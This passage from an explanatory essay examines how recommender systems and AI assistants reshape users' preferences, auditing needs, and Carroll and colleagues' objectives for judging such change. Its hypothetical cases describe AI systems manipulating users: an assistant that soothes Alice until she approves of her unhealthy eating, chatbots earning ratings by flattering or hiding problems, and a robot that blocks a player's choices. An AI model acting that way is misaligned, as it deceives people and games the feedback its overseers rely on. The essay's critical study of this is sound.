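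The less random recommender was also more stable against other users' ratings. (Sharma and colleagues contradict these results in their conclusion, where they write that randomness increases reachability.) Giving people five steps instead of one increased their power over their own feeds and over other people's. A standard matrix-factorisation recommender gave users more control than a recurrent neural network did, but was less stable.

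Because the auditor sets the ratings directly, reachability requires no choice model, but it also can't detect overwriting. If a feed would bring back item A as soon as the user rated it highly, A is fully reachable, even for a user whose preferences have moved to (0, 1) and who no longer wants it. The metric is more useful for people who regret a change, since it measures whether they could undo its effect on their feed. Even then, it assumes they use the best possible strategy, which few people would discover. Akpinar and colleagues suggest averaging over random changes instead.

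### Language models as simulated users

Some recent forecasts use a general language model to simulate users. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys and games, starting from real Amazon histories. The language model wrote a profile of each shopper and periodically revised it based on the items it picked. In each of 15 cycles, it picked one recommended item per shopper, and the recommender then retrained. Recommenders that generate a code for the next item generally kept feeds broader than those that score a list of items, and different users' feeds converged more slowly.

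Yang and colleagues chose simulation because a study of real people over many cycles would be hard to run, control and repeat. But a simulated shopper's preferences change according to how the language model revises the shopper's profile when prompted. The instructions also keep the original profile as an anchor, so the simulation is poorly suited to testing whether a feed could overwrite a person's preferences.

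Other simulators can't show preference change because they give each user a fixed profile. Most simulators do this, according to Wanyan, Hettiachchi and Ma (2025) in *Temporal-Aware User Behaviour Simulation with Large Language Models for Recommender Systems*. Their own simulator updates the profile and matches real behaviour better. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) uses a stronger check, comparing simulated users with the results of real product tests of food recommendations. Both checks measure only behaviour, so a simulator can match the clicks in a product test even if its simulated users' tastes don't change as the real customers' tastes did.

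Even behaviour is hard to predict. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on three months of activity by 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 overall, and longer histories didn't reliably help. Newer models may do better. The simulated users were also too active, too similar to one another and too positive, a result Chen and colleagues describe as a "positive average person". A forecast built on such users would tend to miss people who get fed up and leave, and any small group that is unusually easy to influence.

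The same paper compares how much real and synthetic users' interests drift from day to day. On average, 63% of the categories a real user engaged with over two consecutive days appeared on only one of those days, compared with 17% in a synthetic dataset. This suggests that synthetic users' interests are too stable. But the synthetic dataset doesn't simulate the Kuaishou users, and someone can watch football videos on Monday and cooking videos on Tuesday without any change in preferences.

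*A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) examines simulators that give each user a set of tastes and a separate trait for how long they browse. The browsing trait also affects the simulated tastes, which distorts evaluations that ask simulated users how satisfied they are.

### What an outside auditor would need

An outside auditor would need records of each user's clicks and every slate the user was shown, starting from the first visit, along with the version of the recommender that produced each slate. Clicks are hard to interpret without the rest of the slate. In the YouTube experiments, people watched more one-sided videos largely because more were on offer.

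The data used to predict preference change also needs to be varied. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) models a platform that learns a group's preferences from feedback. In the extreme case, routine feedback carries no information about those preferences. Deliberately showing the group content it would rarely have seen is more informative. An auditor would therefore want data in which some users received random or unusually varied sets of recommendations.

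To forecast a new recommender's effects, the auditor must be able to run it on invented user histories, because every simulated step needs a new slate of recommendations. A published list of ranking weights like X's would not be enough, since each slate also depends on the system's predictions for that user. Reachability tests require similar access, and stability tests require a version of the system trained on altered data. Sharma and colleagues show that an auditor can estimate both reachability and stability without seeing inside the system, by changing ratings slightly and observing the output. But their reachability figures were lower with this method than with full access, so an auditor restricted to queries may underestimate users' control.

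None of these records contains preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a model which predicts behaviour well deserves some trust when it estimates preferences. This is reasonable up to a point, but a model could correctly predict every pick made by the user who picks politics 88% of the time and still be wrong about whether that user's preferences had changed. The auditor would also need to ask some people what they want, before and after randomly assigning them to the old or the new recommender.

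A small trial before full release could provide that evidence, though *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) identifies a bias in such trials. If only 1% of users get the new recommender, creators continue to make content that suits the old one. The new recommender is then tested on that content, which often makes the old one look better than it should. Researchers could misjudge effects on preferences for the same reason. For example, if a new recommender favours gambling streams, creators will have little reason to make more of them until everyone is using that recommender.

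## Whose preferences should judge the change

Even if a platform could forecast exactly how a new feed would change each user, it would still have to decide which changes were good. People may judge a change differently before and after it happens. A thriller reader who comes to love demanding novels may be grateful for the change, but so may someone who comes to love gambling streams.

In the 2024 paper that contains their theorem about long horizons, Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing a judge.

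### A model in which the user's evaluations change

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of the possible states of the world, the actions a system can take, a rule for what follows each action, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues let it change in what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

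- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible states of the user's mind, each written θ
- A, the actions the system can take
- T, the probability of each new world state and each new θ, given the present ones and the action
- R_θ, a separate reward function for each θ

Each reward function can score any step, including steps when the user is in a different state of mind. The model can therefore represent someone who objects now to a future in which they are happily manipulated.

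A policy that is best under one reward function may be terrible under another. If no policy is best under every reward function a user could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous", and the designer has to choose which reward function scores each step. They prove that once the designer has chosen, the problem has the same best policies as an ordinary decision process whose state includes the whole history, so standard methods can solve it.

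Adding the user's preferences, θ, to the state of an ordinary decision process doesn't avoid the choice either, because the reward formula must still use the preferences from before, during or after each step. The obvious choice is the preferences during the step, which engagement scores already use.

It is also unclear which changes in θ are changes in preference. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another, but few people would call that a new preference. Carroll and colleagues leave this distinction to the method that measures people's evaluations, and concede that current methods don't separate preferences from mood, hunger and mistaken beliefs.

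### Bob, Diana and Derek

In this model, Bob is either in his natural state or a believer in conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob scores these actions very differently depending on which state he is in.

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
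| Bob the believer | 100 | −100 |

Natural Bob gives −100 to every showing, even one that he would enjoy at the time. If the system always shows him conspiracy theories, the scores he gives at the time add up over H steps to

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

Doing nothing yields 10H. It wins by 20 to 0 over two steps, but loses by 30 to 100 over three. (A table in the paper's appendix lists this as a case where influence is best at every horizon, which these figures contradict.) Over ten steps, the result depends on who does the scoring:

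| Who scores all ten steps | Always show | Never show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Bob | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob the believer | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 800 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 100 |

Most people would side with natural Bob. But Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, Diana rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once she has energy, she rates being nudged 100, including when the nudge comes while she is tired, and being left alone −100.

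Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many people would side with the version of her that the system produced. Any formula that uses only these numbers will recommend the same policy for both, which will be wrong for one of them if natural Bob and energetic Diana are the right judges. The engagement score had this fault when it gave 5.7 to both novels and gambling streams, but the argument also applies to formulas that give weight to earlier preferences.

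One could object that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, such as whether the system tells people the truth. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that designers of a general-purpose system could find and record every such fact. They also point out that tired Diana may be right, since people are entitled to an evening on the couch.

Carroll and colleagues adapted the third character, Derek, from an example in the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. The character's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he finds he dislikes it and rates each further step −10.

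Derek the poet's verdict is harder to dismiss than that of Bob the believer, whom the system misled, because Derek knows what a poet's life is like. But the younger Derek expected to be unhappy and wanted to write anyway. Whether the assistant should encourage him depends on whether his life goes better when he achieves what he most wants or when he enjoys living it.

### The eight objectives

Here are the eight objectives and the policy each one favours for Bob and Derek. Bob starts in his natural state, Derek starts with his ambition, and the horizon is longer than two steps.

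| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Bob | Derek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The user's at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
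| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at that step, but the system may not alter their course | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | The user's at that step, ignoring later steps | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set the user could come to have, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

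Carroll and colleagues think the system should leave both men alone, though they say readers may disagree. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD guarantee this, because under both the system does nothing, which also means leaving Diana on her couch.

### Judging each step by the user at that step

A recommender that maximises long-run engagement approximately maximises real-time reward. This objective is attractive because it lets users judge each moment as they live through it.

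In Bob's case, it adds −100 from one version of him to 900 from another. The sum is meaningful only if a point is worth the same to both versions and if the value of a life is the total value of its moments. Philosophers dispute both assumptions.

The first assumption is hard to check, because natural Bob could exaggerate if he knew how the system used his answers. Over ten steps, strengthening his objection from −100 to −1,000 would lower the total for conversion from 800 to −100, and the system would leave him alone. But if Bob the believer then raised his rating from 100 to 200, the total would return to 800, and the two could keep reversing the result by exaggerating further.

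Real-time reward can even favour a policy that every version of the user rejects. Carroll and colleagues give an example with two states of mind. The user originally rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, they rate these at 25 and 20. Both versions prefer to be left alone. But over five steps, leaving them alone yields 25, while influencing them four times and then stopping yields 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85.

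A defender could reply that this user is better off, because the worst experience after the change scores 20 and the best one before it scores 5. Carroll and colleagues would respect the choice that both versions of the user agree on. The reply is reasonable if the scores measure wellbeing on a common scale, but we have little reason to think engagement scores do, since a person who clicks four times as often isn't necessarily four times as happy.

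### Judging by the user at the end

The argument for final reward is that people often understand an experience better in hindsight. Its weakness is that the system chooses what preferences a person will have when looking back. Even with a horizon of one step, the best policy under final reward is to convert Bob, because the believer rates that step 100, while natural Bob would have rated being left alone only 10.

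Final reward favours influence more than engagement does, because it ignores how the user values each item when it is shown. In the five-step example, suppose item B is (0, 1.1) instead of (0, 1.5). A feed of B then earns 4.18 in engagement, less than the 5 that A earns. But a user who ends at (0, 1) retrospectively values every showing of B at 1.1, including the first, for a total of 5.5. A system that maximises final reward therefore changes the user's preferences, while one that maximises engagement over the same five steps does not.

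It also leads to an odd policy for Derek. The assistant encourages him to live as a poet until the last step, then stops. He goes back to his old life and old ambition, and because he admires poets again, he gives his miserable years as a poet a high score.

Carroll and colleagues compare final reward with the way developers train chatbots on people's ratings. The rater judges a reply after reading it, so a reply can earn a good rating by flattering the rater or hiding a problem. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a longer-term case in which Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so it soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly and approving of everything the assistant did, which would have horrified her when she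 made the request.

### Judging by the user at the start

Initial reward avoids this problem because it evaluates the change using the preferences the user had at the start, which the system can't alter afterwards. Developers use something close to this objective when they learn what a user wants and then train a system on that fixed record.

As Bob's case showed, the result can be reward lock-in, and the system may also restore old preferences after they change. If Bob was a believer at the start and later recovers, the system's best policy is to convert him again, even though he now objects. Remeasuring his preferences regularly may not help, because he will ask to stay a believer for as long as he is one.

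Carroll and colleagues also describe lock-in in *Overcooked*, a cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three onions in a pot and one plate to serve it on. The human player gets up to one point of enjoyment for each onion or plate they deliver, on top of the game's own score. The number θ divides this enjoyment between the two jobs:

Enjoyment = θ × onions delivered + (1 − θ) × plates delivered

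Doing a job makes the player like it more. Delivering an onion moves θ, the player's preference for onions, halfway to 1, and delivering a plate halves it. Suppose θ starts at 0, so the player enjoys only plates. A robot that maximises reward under these initial preferences has an incentive to block the player from picking up an onion, even when the onion would help them both to score. One delivery would raise θ to 0.5, and the player would then spend time on onions, which earn no reward under the initial preferences.

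A robot that maximises real-time reward has the opposite incentive. An onion-lover can get three points of enjoyment from each soup and a plate-lover only one, so the robot blocks the plates until the player gives in and learns to like onions. Carroll and colleagues reasoned through these cases without training the robots, but the cases show that both objectives can reward a system for restricting what a person can do.

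Initial reward can also push people away from their initial preferences. Derek's original ambition favours becoming a poet, but becoming one makes him lose that ambition. The assistant would then keep encouraging him even though he dislikes every day of the life he once wanted. The policy would stay the same if he rated each day −1,000 instead of −10, because his later scores don't count.

### Natural preferences, short horizons and chosen judges

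Natural shifts reward evaluates a system using the preferences people would have had without its influence, which the random-feed baseline is meant to approximate. It reduces lock-in because the preferences used for evaluation can change over time. But Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so this objective, too, favours pushing him into poetry. It also gives a system no credit for helping someone develop better preferences than they would have reached alone.

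Constrained real-time reward scores each moment by the user's current preferences, but allows only policies that leave every way those preferences could develop exactly as likely as it would be without the system. This rules out influence by definition, but also almost everything else a recommender could do, since most recommendations change someone's preferences slightly.

A myopic system won't take −100 now for a gain later, so it doesn't show natural Bob conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when it starts making recommendations to him, it keeps showing them to him.

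Privileged reward requires the designer to choose the right judge. Philosophers have proposed idealised judges, such as the person you would be if you were calm, impartial and fully informed. Nobody can put a user into that state and ask what they want, so the designer has to guess. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, add that the ideal is open to dispute, because some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional and would not accept the judgement of a calmer version of themselves.

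### Giving every version of the user a veto

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. Let V_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when a single state of mind θ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

V_θ(π) ≥ V_θ(doing nothing) for every θ the user could reach

Each version of the user compares having the system with not having it, and can veto it. The system must use a policy that no version vetoes and that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other unvetoed policy is better for one version without being worse for another. Each version compares only its own scores, so nobody has to decide how many of natural Bob's points equal one of the believer's.

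In the five-step example, let a feed of A stand for doing nothing, and add a third item, C = (1, 0.5), a thriller with some literary merit. Each version of the user scores five showings of each item:

| Version of the user | Always A | Always B | Always C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The original user vetoes B. C passes because the original user loses nothing and the other two gain. The system could therefore show C even if doing so gradually gave the user a taste for demanding novels. ParetoUD can allow a change in preferences, which constrained real-time reward never does.

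The result depends on what counts as doing nothing. If the platform already shows everyone B, the user at (0, 1) vetoes both A and C, so under the test the platform keeps a feed that has overwritten people's preferences.

The veto also makes the test very cautious. Natural Bob and tired Diana both block any influence, and each further version a user might become adds another possible veto. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes, so the test would often lead to inaction in practice. This is true of the first half, since doing nothing is never worse than itself. But inaction fails the second half whenever a better policy passes, as C does here. The objection is therefore strongest where people's possible preferences conflict sharply, and Carroll and colleagues accept it there. They suggest that if no action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

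The test can be too cautious, but it can also approve an influence that makes someone miserable. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The system can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD selects this policy. All the versions of Charlie would rather he drank more, but the score he experiences falls from −1 to −5 because he now worries constantly.

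The original Charlie's score leaves out the anxiety because he doesn't feel it. The anxious Charlie feels it whichever policy he is scoring, so it cancels out of his comparison. Carroll and colleagues mark this policy as hard to assess. It shows that even when every version of a person agrees about a policy's results, their scores can leave out the harm done in producing them.

### Limits on influence

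Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* sets five constraints on the system's policies instead of looking for one correct score. The system estimates what would be good for the user and tries to provide it within those constraints. The paper models the user's beliefs separately from their preferences, which it divides into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values.

| Constraint | What it requires | Formula |
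| --- | --- | --- |
| Inner coherence | The layers of the user's preferences don't conflict too much over time | Σ γ^t × conflict at step t ≤ tolerance |
| Reflective endorsement | The user is not too dissatisfied when looking back from the end | Dissatisfaction at the end ≤ tolerance |
| Bounded influence | The system doesn't move preferences too far from a baseline | Σ Δ_t ≤ budget, and Δ_t ≤ δ_max at every step |
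| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind the user's preferences don't grow | Expected error at step t+1 ≤ error at step t |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what the user wants, the more it keeps their options open | None |

In the first formula, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give distant conflicts less weight. In the third, Δ_t is the distance between average preferences under the system and under the baseline at step t.

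The five-step example shows how bounded influence works. If a feed of A is the baseline, preferences stay at (1, 0). A feed of B produces distances from the baseline preferences of 0, 0.89, 1.41, 1.41 and 1.41, for a total of 5.14. A budget of 5 on the total would rule out the feed of B, and so would a cap of 1 on each step.

Kanwal and Tran's formula caps how far preferences can be from the baseline at any step, although they describe the cap as a limit on how fast preferences may change. A cap of 1 therefore allows a feed to move someone by 0.9 in a single step, but not to reach a distance of 1.41 over a hundred small steps. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare preferences at each step with those at the step before.

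The budget restricts early changes more than late ones because it adds up the distance at every step. A permanent shift of 0.1 exhausts a budget of 5 after 50 steps, whether or not the user likes the change. But a system that waits until the last step to move someone all the way to (0, 1) uses only 1.41, even if that change lasts for years after the period the formula covers.

Some of the other constraints have loopholes too. Kanwal and Tran illustrate inner coherence with someone who works long hours to support their family and neglects them as a result. Kanwal and Tran would want a system to help this person change how they work, but the measured conflict also disappears if the person stops caring about the family. Reflective endorsement relies on the final user's judgment, as final reward does, so a system can satisfy it by producing a user who approves. Bounded influence makes this harder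 because it limits how far the final user can differ from the baseline one. The constraints are therefore more useful together than separately.

Of the five constraints, epistemic integrity is the most promising for separating Bob's case from Diana's. If the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to Bob increases his factual errors, and the constraint forbids it without anyone choosing between his preferences before and after the change. A nudge to go running gives Diana no false beliefs, so the constraint allows it. Kanwal and Tran add that it applies only to factual errors, not to moral disagreements, and that it needs care where the evidence is thin. As written, it also has no baseline, so a system would violate it if a user picked up a false belief from a friend.

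The paper leaves open the choice of baseline, how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict, dissatisfaction, distance and factual error, and where to set the tolerances. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that each of these choices in their untested framework involves a judgement about what is good for people. A designer who chose a generous budget and a permissive baseline could approve almost any feed.

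### Judging how the change happened

Charlie's anxiety and Bob's false beliefs suggest judging the method of influence as well as its result. Franklin and colleagues argue for judging both, and distinguish meta-preferences from "preference-change preferences", which concern how a person's preferences form. Someone may want to be fitter and still object to an app that makes them fitter by frightening them. In their view, a preference can be the product of manipulation even if the person is glad to have it.

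Several existing accounts explain what makes influence wrong. The philosopher Ben Colburn argues that hidden influence undermines autonomy because it prevents people from correctly understanding why they want what they want. On this view, manipulation and induced addiction are wrong, while learning and deliberately working on one's own character are acceptable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls influence manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. A 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act based a ban on both method and result, covering systems that use subliminal techniques to distort behaviour in ways that cause physical or psychological harm.

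The main advantage of judging the method is that people may agree about methods even when they disagree about results. Natural Bob and Bob the believer want opposite feeds, but both would probably object to a feed that deceived them. A platform also knows more about its methods than about its users' minds. Without estimating anyone's preferences, it can check whether it hides its reasons for a recommendation or makes a setting hard to find.

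In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that preferences change and conflict too much to serve as the target for a broadly useful AI system. They propose that developers instead hold each system to standards that suit its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. They present this as a research agenda.

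A role gives some guidance where the eight objectives conflict. If Alice had asked a good human assistant to refuse her requests for fast food and later changed her mind, the assistant would probably remind her of this and might ask what had changed. They would not spend months persuading her that her health didn't matter. A good librarian recommends books that may change a reader, but doesn't hide the others. These standards are vaguer than a formula, though people already use them to judge one another. As with the tutor baseline, an entertainment feed has no obvious counterpart, and companies, users and regulators might negotiate for a long time without agreeing on one.

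A strict version of the test would also rule out too much. People acquire many tastes without reflection, by hearing a song often or growing up with certain foods. If influence has to engage reflective choice, a radio station that slowly teaches its listeners to love jazz fails the test, as does a feed that teaches them to love gambling. A workable test would have to allow some unreflective influence, and then the difference between the two cases again depends on the tastes they produce.

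### When the system produces the endorsement

If a test asks people whether they approve of a change, the change itself may have produced their approval. Alice approves at the end, and Bob the believer would say that the system had opened his eyes. Asking about methods instead of results doesn't fully solve this, because a system that can change what people want may also change what they think of its methods. After years with a feed that learns from everything they do, a user may no longer mind being watched.

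Designers could ask people for approval before the system has influenced them. That would protect Bob and the original Alice, but it would bring back lock-in. Derek's case also shows that someone can sincerely approve a change in advance and still dislike the life it leads to.

Standards that other people set are harder for a system to corrupt, because it would have to change many people at once. This is an argument for the negotiated standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. A very large platform does influence many people at once, including some of the negotiators, but people who don't use it and rules written before it existed give the standards some independence from it.

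Approval of the change can still count as evidence, especially if it lasts. If people go without a system for several months, learn how it influenced them and still approve, it is less likely that the system caused their approval. It remains possible, since an overwritten preference may not come back.

### People who want to change

Some people want a system to change them, so a ban on influence would also harm users. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence is the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Franklin and colleagues mention people who have racist or sexist instincts and wish they didn't. A system that served those instincts would satisfy the person's preferences but work against what they want to become.

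A request for change deserves weight but isn't always decisive. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, someone who vaguely wishes they liked opera hasn't asked to be shown it for a year. People may also ask for methods that would be wrong without their consent. A smoker might want an app to steer them away from cigarettes without telling them each time, because the reminders make them want to smoke. Hidden influence seems acceptable here because the smoker agreed to it beforehand and can cancel it.

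The hardest requests to handle are those that a person later takes back. When Diana has energy, she signs up for nudges that will annoy her when she is tired, and once she is tired, she tells the trainer to stop. If the trainer always obeys her latest instruction, it can't help her with the weakness she hired it for, but if it always obeys her earliest, she can't change her mind. As a compromise, the trainer could stop at once for the evening but cancel the programme only if Diana confirms the next morning.

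Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent such wishes directly, because its reward functions score actions and events but not changes from one state of mind to another. They suggest extending the model so that people could score the changes themselves. Diana could then give a high score to becoming energetic and a low one to being nagged, and Charlie could object to being frightened. The designer would still have to decide whether to use the scores people gave before the change or after it.
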